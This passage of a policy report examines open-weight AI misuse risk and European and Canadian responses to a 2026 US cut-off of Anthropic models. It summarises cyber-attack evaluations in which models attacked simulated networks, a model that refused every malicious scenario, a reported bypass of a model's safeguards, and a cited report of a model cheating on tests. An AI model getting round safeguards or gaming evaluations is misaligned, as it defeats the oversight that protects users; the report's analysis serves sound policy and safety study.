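Cost is a minor obstacle. With the same compute per token, filtering Kolibri's 24 trillion training tokens would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.7% of its training compute. This would cost around $30,000 at the efficiency of Kolibri's main training phase. It would be harder to make a filter that works as well in German as in English.

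The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature", and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how well they will eventually work.

### Evidence of misuse

The clearest harm so far comes from image models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

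Public evidence of hacking with open-weight language models is limited. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write commands, and linked it to Russian state hackers. The malware reached the model through an online service that could have blocked its access. A month later the security company ESET reported finding the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran on an open-weight model from OpenAI, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Many more cases may have gone undetected, since nobody can monitor private copies of the models.

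Tests give a better idea of what the models could do. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In a second test, the models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The table shows results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

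| Model | Weights | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | Browser flaws fully exploited (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | open | 11 | none | not given |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | open | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Strongest American models | closed | 28.5 | 6 to 7 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack a simulated network, and it succeeded once in ten attempts. But the network had no defenders and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows a danger to small, badly protected networks rather than to a bank's.

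Japan's AI Safety Institute found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had more than double its predecessor's ability to develop attack code (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). When the security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, it refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In separate tests of finding flaws in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it may be worse at finding new flaws than its scores suggest.

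Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

In biology, good test results are weaker evidence of danger, because a person still has to carry out the model's advice. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models now beat experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems. CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. But in a trial run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a harmless series of laboratory tasks, and AI models did not measurably help them. Of those who could use the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.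 With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, and models have improved a great deal since then.

### What a new release adds

Much of the policy debate concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that from existing models and other tools. OpenAI assessed this risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, so OpenAI released the original.

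Kimi K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than the best closed models, but on average it got six steps further into the simulated network than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive tests for releases that are more capable than the best closed models. That standard is too lenient for a model that could help with attacks. A criminal who uses a closed model risks being detected and losing the account, so the strongest downloadable model is the better baseline.

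*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that small additions to risk also accumulate. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 10%, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but the total risk would be 2.6 times its starting level.

By the stricter baseline, most models from Europe and Korea add very little, because the leading Chinese open-weight models are stronger. Somebody looking for help with an attack has no obvious reason to choose A.X-K2 or Kolibri. But Mistral Large 4 needs a closer look because of its good result in cybersecurity. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published an assessment of it like the one of Kimi K3.

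A model that isn't the strongest can also matter if it makes an existing ability much cheaper or lets it run on ordinary computers. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about 85 dollars with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

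Each new Chinese open-weight release raises the level of capability available to everyone. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have about half a year to fix the vulnerabilities those models can find before open-weight models can find them too. Releasing a European model that is a year behind the best closed models does not shorten that time.

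This would change if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would remain available, but the baseline would stop rising. Mistral might pass it within a year or so, and after that each stronger Mistral release would give attackers something new.

### How governments treat open weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. In July, officials had also discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued final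 rules by early December. Even simplified licensing would give the Chinese government a chance to stop a release before the weights became public and could no longer be withdrawn.

The United States has so far not restricted published weights. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. According to The Next Web, the Trump administration's framework for testing new models also leaves out open ones. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to support safer American open-weight models so that users don't have to rely on Chinese ones. That would help honest users but do little about misuse, because attackers could keep using the Chinese models.

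Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints, but that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. AISI describes the benefits of open weights as real, but says that no current approach guarantees safety and recommends combining several partial ones.

### Between open and closed

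Developers can delay publishing a model's weights instead of withholding them permanently. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, and watched for misuse between releases. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model in the meantime and published their first results on 23 July. Eleven days is enough time for a preliminary test in one field, but not for a trial with human volunteers.

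Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety tests before publishing GLM-5.3. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly attributed such a delay to safety, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training seems to have had little effect, since the published model refused none of Irregular's scenarios. A delay is useful only if the developer is willing to change or cancel the release when the tests go badly.

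A company can also publish an older model. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after moving on to Grok 4. For a leading company, such a release adds little risk in fields where other developers' open-weight models have already caught up. This approach is less attractive for a company like Mistral, whose newest model is already behind and would be hard to sell another year later.

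Developers can also keep the weights private and offer the model only to users they have vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes widening access in steps as the developer demonstrates that the model is safe. Restricted access suits research and defence, but a European ministry would still depend on whoever runs the servers.

A ministry could avoid that dependence by receiving a private copy of the weights under contract. Nobody could switch off its model, and the developer would not have to publish the weights. But small firms and independent researchers would lose access, and each copy is another target for thieves. If all 27 EU governments held a copy, and each copy had an independent 2% chance of being stolen per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 42%.

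### EUROPA's duty to publish

EUROPA must publish its weights, and applicants had to commit to "open science principles", according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. The European Commission promises a model that is "openly available" and performs "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". A model that met both descriptions would be far more capable than any open-weight model today.

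That probably won't happen, because the prize is unlikely to fund a model of that quality. Publishing a model somewhat weaker than the best Chinese ones would help attackers very little.

If the model did reach the frontier, the Commission would have a conflict, because it chose the project and requires publication, while its AI Office would have to make sure the developers reduce systemic risks. Even if the model stayed below the AI Act's compute threshold, the Commission could designate it as a systemic risk. The Commission does not appear to have said whether the duty to publish would still apply if the model proved seriously dangerous in tests. It could allow a delay, accept an earlier version for public release, or give the strongest version only to public institutions and vetted researchers. Agreeing on this would be easier now than after the model is finished and a release date has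 been promised.

Filtering the training data has to happen even earlier. If it used as much compute per token as in *Deep Ignorance*, it would take about 0.2% of the compute for the possible EUROPA model estimated above, though the filter would have to work in 24 languages. EUROPA can still filter its data if its main training run has not begun.

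## Dependence on American models and the case for building one's own

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department left Anthropic's customers without its two most capable models for 19 days. Companies in Europe and Canada could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its American rivals, which were better than anything built in either place. Many European and Canadian politicians nonetheless took the interruption as proof that their countries need AI of their own. A home-built model would matter more if a cut-off covered more American models, but even then a downloaded open-weight model on locally owned chips could do much of the same work at far lower cost.

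### The restrictions of April and June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but offered it only to selected customers. Its reason, according to Gillies and Ma's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026), was that the model could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most European authorities had to wait. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security opened talks with Anthropic but could not test the model, according to The Decoder. In early June, Anthropic was preparing to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. But on 1 July the European Commission said that ENISA still had no effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos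 access* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to one of its own new models, IAPP reported.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

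The government believed somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, which other models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on 26 June allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

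### Reactions abroad

British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). French politicians from the far left to the far right called for technological independence, and several wanted more support for Mistral. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). The German internet industry association eco warned that the loss could weaken cybersecurity (*Anthropic Embargo*, 2026).

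Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reacted more calmly, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify". Eight days before the order, he had launched a 2.3-billion-dollar AI strategy that includes a national supercomputer, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. On 29 October the government announced that it would invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere in return for shares, according to Trinh (2026), *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*. At the reported valuation of 20 billion US dollars, the full amount would buy 5 to 6% of the company. With a stake of that size, the government can't block a sale to an American buyer unless the contract gives it special rights.

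In September, German digital minister Karsten Wildberger warned of growing dependence on American companies, according to *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI* (2026). But in October the government announced a partnership with Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros, to bring more of the company's chips to Germany. Speaking about AI in early November, Chancellor Friedrich Merz saw no reason to put speed above everything else, according to freenet.de's *Merz* (2026).

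### Building a frontier model

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, makes the fullest case for a European frontier model in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The council considers it risky to concentrate on applications and leave models to others, because foreign suppliers may withdraw the newest models just when Europeans need them to defend against hackers. It wants governments to reserve part of their public supercomputers for frontier research and to favour European suppliers when they buy software.

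The council also worries about staff. Few employers in France besides Mistral and AMI Labs offer work on frontier models, so the best people leave. The June order affected the foreign employees of American laboratories, and the council sees this as a chance to recruit some of them.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, warned that Europe risked "total irrelevance" without sovereign technology, according to Digital Journal's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026). Cohere sells such technology, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the warning.

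Money is the obvious difficulty. Nine days before the order, the Commission had presented a sovereignty package with a target of 422 billion euros of investment over ten years, with the financing still undecided. That averages about 42 billion euros a year, roughly a fifteenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026, and it has to cover chips, cloud services and data centres as well as models.

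### Smaller models and wider use

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models instead. Wachter doubts an all-out race is worth the cost if the gap is only a few percentage points, and thinks talk of a race mostly helps the companies already in it.

The gap is larger than that on broad tests, where Mistral Large 4 scores less than half as much as the best American models. But Wachter's argument doesn't depend on the gap being small everywhere, since many everyday tasks don't require the best model. The German researchers Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in October. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, they considered the Nvidia partnership sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software, and thought specific applications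 offered Europe its best chance of catching up. Aleph Alpha's founder had already concluded in 2024 that a European language model alone was not enough for a business.

Canada's strategy aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Reaching that target would probably do more for the economy than a somewhat better Canadian model. The policy's weakness is that it relies on others to keep publishing good models.

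### Pooling resources

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such countries are often called middle powers because they have money and good researchers but far less AI capacity than the United States or China.

Canada and Germany have gone furthest towards cooperation of this kind. They announced a Digital Alliance in December 2025. On 14 February 2026 Wildberger and the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed a declaration of intent in Munich and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists secure computing, research that leads to products, and training skilled people as the areas of work. It gives no budget, computing target or plan for a joint model,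 though a German account, *Stronger together*, mentions plans to invest jointly in computing capacity. Canada issued a similar statement with Finland in April, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026).

By November, both governments in the alliance had announced an investment in LawZero and support for Cohere after its merger with Aleph Alpha, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's neural networks, tries to build AI that is safe by design. Wildberger calls the alliance's approach "sovereignty through partnership".

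The most ambitious version is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist in Aachen, and the European research network he co-founded have campaigned for one since 2018. In January 2025, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations published a detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*. It proposed a public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, open to partners outside the EU, at a cost of 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years. The four American companies spend that much in about 20 days. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has used the same name for the planned gigafactories, though these would mostly supply computing power to others rather than do research.

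If five countries combine equal amounts of computing power, their joint model can use five times as much as any of them could alone. According to a 2024 estimate, better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a single country would gain the same advantage by waiting about a year and a half. Recent Chinese models suggest a faster rate, which would shorten the wait to about seven months. A joint project is therefore worthwhile only if governments agree quickly on where to build it, who leads it and who may use the results. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, four years after its founders signed its convention.

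### Securing access by contract or treaty

Others think Europe should secure access to American models, since it won't match them soon. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a permanent transatlantic forum where governments and regulators can settle conflicts over frontier models before the next one breaks out. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, wants better procedures for such emergencies. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that Europeans who say they are better off without these models are giving bad advice, because banks and hospitals need them to find security flaws before attackers do.

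Anthropic shut its models down within hours because the law required it to, and no clause in a customer's contract could have changed that. In a contract, a supplier can promise compensation, early notice where the law allows it, or help with moving to another model, but only governments can promise, through an agreement with each other, that allies will keep their access.

Even close partners had no such promise in June. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supply, but their citizens lost access like everyone else's. The Commerce Department's first exceptions were for organisations in the United States.

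The German government is also betting on closer ties, according to its critic Markus Beckedahl. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), Beckedahl says the idea is that if American companies build enough data centres in Germany, the two economies will be so entangled that nothing can happen to Germany. He finds this absurd. The idea has some merit, because a company with billions invested in Germany has good reason to lobby against a cut-off. But Anthropic also had good reason to keep its foreign customers and could not prevent the order.

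In March, after President Trump had ordered the US government to cancel its contracts with Anthropic, a Social Democratic politician suggested that Germany take the more direct step of offering to bring the company to Europe, according to DW's *AI* (2026). This looks even harder after June. If the United States treats a frontier model as a controlled export, Anthropic would need permission to take its best models along.

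### Working for international limits

Others want middle powers to use their influence to slow the race rather than join it. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of countries that would ban the development of AI far beyond human ability, monitor research, and restrict trade with countries that stay outside. The larger the coalition, the more the United States or China would lose by refusing to join.

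Middle powers have some bargaining power. If the Netherlands withheld its chip-printing machines and South Korea its memory chips, new data centres everywhere would suffer. But this would also hurt both countries' best companies and invite American retaliation, and neither government has shown any sign of wanting to try it. The plan is more credible as a way to push for an agreement that the United States and China already half want than as a way to force one on them.

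A halt also conflicts with the plans for national frontier models. A government that has just spent billions on catching up will find it hard to argue for stopping before its own model is ready.

### How likely another cut-off is

French MP Philippe Latombe called the June order a clear case of a "kill switch". Christakis disagrees, arguing that the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and used export controls because no other law would have worked as fast. Export controls apply to foreigners, so the order had to be worded as a restriction on them.

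This is convincing for the first two weeks, when Americans had no access either, but less so for the days after 26 June, when some American organisations could use Mythos 5 again and European ones could not. The government may not have set out to exclude its allies, but once it had the choice, it allowed American organisations access first.

The French council also cites two older cases. In 2019 Adobe announced that it would cut off its customers in Venezuela to comply with an American order, and the French judge Nicolas Guillou of the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since the United States put him under sanctions. Both cases involved deliberate sanctions, so they are poor evidence of what would happen to Germany or Canada as a whole. The council considers it unlikely that ordinary services such as cloud hosting would be cut off on a large scale or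 for long.

A long cut-off would also be expensive for the United States. In *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, Küsters expected a quick reversal, partly because Anthropic was planning to go public, and the reversal came within three weeks. One such suspension a year would leave customers without the newest models about 5% of the time. Many companies could tolerate that, but a hospital under cyberattack could not wait for access to return.

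One case is too few to estimate the probability of another cut-off, so the law is a better guide. The Commerce Department had never before treated remote use of an AI model as an export, and its published opinions had indicated that it was not one, as Mayer Brown notes. An American customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. A ruling against the government would make another sudden cut-off harder, though the court may dismiss the case because the order is no longer in effect. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clear authority over remote access. If it passes without an exemption for allies, European governments will have good reason to plan for more such orders.

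### What a model a year behind can replace

The value of a home-built model in a cut-off depends on what else customers can still use.

| What becomes unavailable | Best substitute for a European customer | What a European model a year behind would add |
|---|---|---|
| one American company's newest models, as in June 2026 | its older models and its American rivals' newest ones | almost nothing |
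| all American model services | Chinese open-weight models | a substitute for customers who can't use Chinese models |
| American models and American cloud services | open-weight models on locally owned chips | the same, if it runs on such chips |
| all American models, after China has stopped publishing new ones | open-weight models already downloaded | more each year, as the old downloads become outdated |

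The last three cases haven't happened. In the second, much depends on whether customers trust Chinese models. Küsters fears that American restrictions will drive Europeans towards these models, although their training is opaque and they may contain censorship or hidden behaviour. He therefore wants competitive European open-weight models, but considers self-sufficiency unrealistic. Better tests for hidden behaviour could strengthen or weaken his case, depending on whether the Chinese models passed.

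Another weakness of a follower's model is that it doesn't yet have the newest and most dangerous abilities, which are the ones governments are most likely to restrict. Mistral therefore could not have replaced the models withdrawn in June.

Even a model that is only good enough for everyday work improves a government's bargaining position, because a threat to cut off access to American models matters less to a country that can manage without them. Carney made the same point when he said it is "never a good idea to have one option". Nobody seems to have published good figures on how much work would stop if access were lost. A ministry could find out by moving its staff to Kolibri or Mistral Large 4 for a week and recording which tasks failed. If nearly everything still worked, it would already be protected against a cutoff and could leave building frontier models to others.

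### Chips and cloud services

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels of control in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025): the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its chips. When a German firm rents an American cloud service in Frankfurt, only the location is German. With the Schwarz Group's STACKIT service, the owner is German as well, but the AI chips will probably still be American.

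The three levels fail at different speeds. An American company can shut down a service within hours, even if it is hosted in France, though the French council thinks local hosting might help in negotiations. The council also warns that new data centres in France will do little to make the country more independent if American companies take most of the capacity.

Losing the supply of new chips would take effect much more slowly, because installed chips keep running. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. As a rough guide to how fast chips wear out, about 220 of the 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 failed or had faulty memory in 54 days, a rate of about 9% a year. If every one of these faults had destroyed a chip, a set of 768 chips, the number used for Kolibri, would still have about 580 left after three years, so its owner could keep running Kolibri for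 a long time.

Owning the servers and keeping a copy of the weights therefore protects against a sudden cut-off, even when the chips are American. This favours European cloud companies more than European models. The EU has so far been cautious here as well. Nolan reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard under the Commission's proposal, and that the economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

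Chip dependence could become a more urgent problem if the United States restricted sales to allies again or required chips that their maker can disable remotely. Canada and Germany agreed in June to work together on chip supply (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains*, 2026). Their cooperation can make existing supply chains more reliable, but not less dependent on Nvidia.

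### What each policy does to safety

Christakis points out an irony in the European anger. The American government had ordered a powerful model withdrawn because it believed that people could get around the safeguards, which is the kind of intervention Europe has long called for. The order worked because one company controlled every copy. If Europe had an equally capable model, the order would have left it running even if it was just as dangerous, and stopping both would have required two governments to agree that the danger was real.

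This drawback arises only if a European project reaches the frontier, so the policy is riskiest if it succeeds. The French council, which supports the policy, considers claims of catastrophic risk far from scientific consensus and suspects that they serve the largest companies. A laboratory that shared this view would probably publish its weights and resist international limits. Germany and Canada, which are funding LawZero together, seem to take the danger more seriously, though their support for Cohere is mainly industrial policy.

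Concentrating on smaller models adds the least danger but leaves decisions about the most capable systems to others. One joint laboratory would be easier to guard and inspect than five national ones. With 35 billion euros, it would also be a much more serious competitor than any of them. Its effect on safety would depend on whether its members could agree to stop it.

Agreements on access can improve safety directly if they include the right to test. The UK AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, while the German security office only had conversations about Mythos Preview in the spring. Britain evidently didn't need a developer comparable to Mistral to get access, since it has none. It had an institute whose work was useful to Anthropic, and its close relationship with the United States probably helped.

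Supporters of national models often say that only countries with a strong developer will have a say over the technology. The next restricted release will be a fair test of this claim. If France, which has such a developer, gets early access and Britain doesn't, that will support their claim. If testing institutes again get access first, Germany could gain more influence by building an institute than by paying for another large model.
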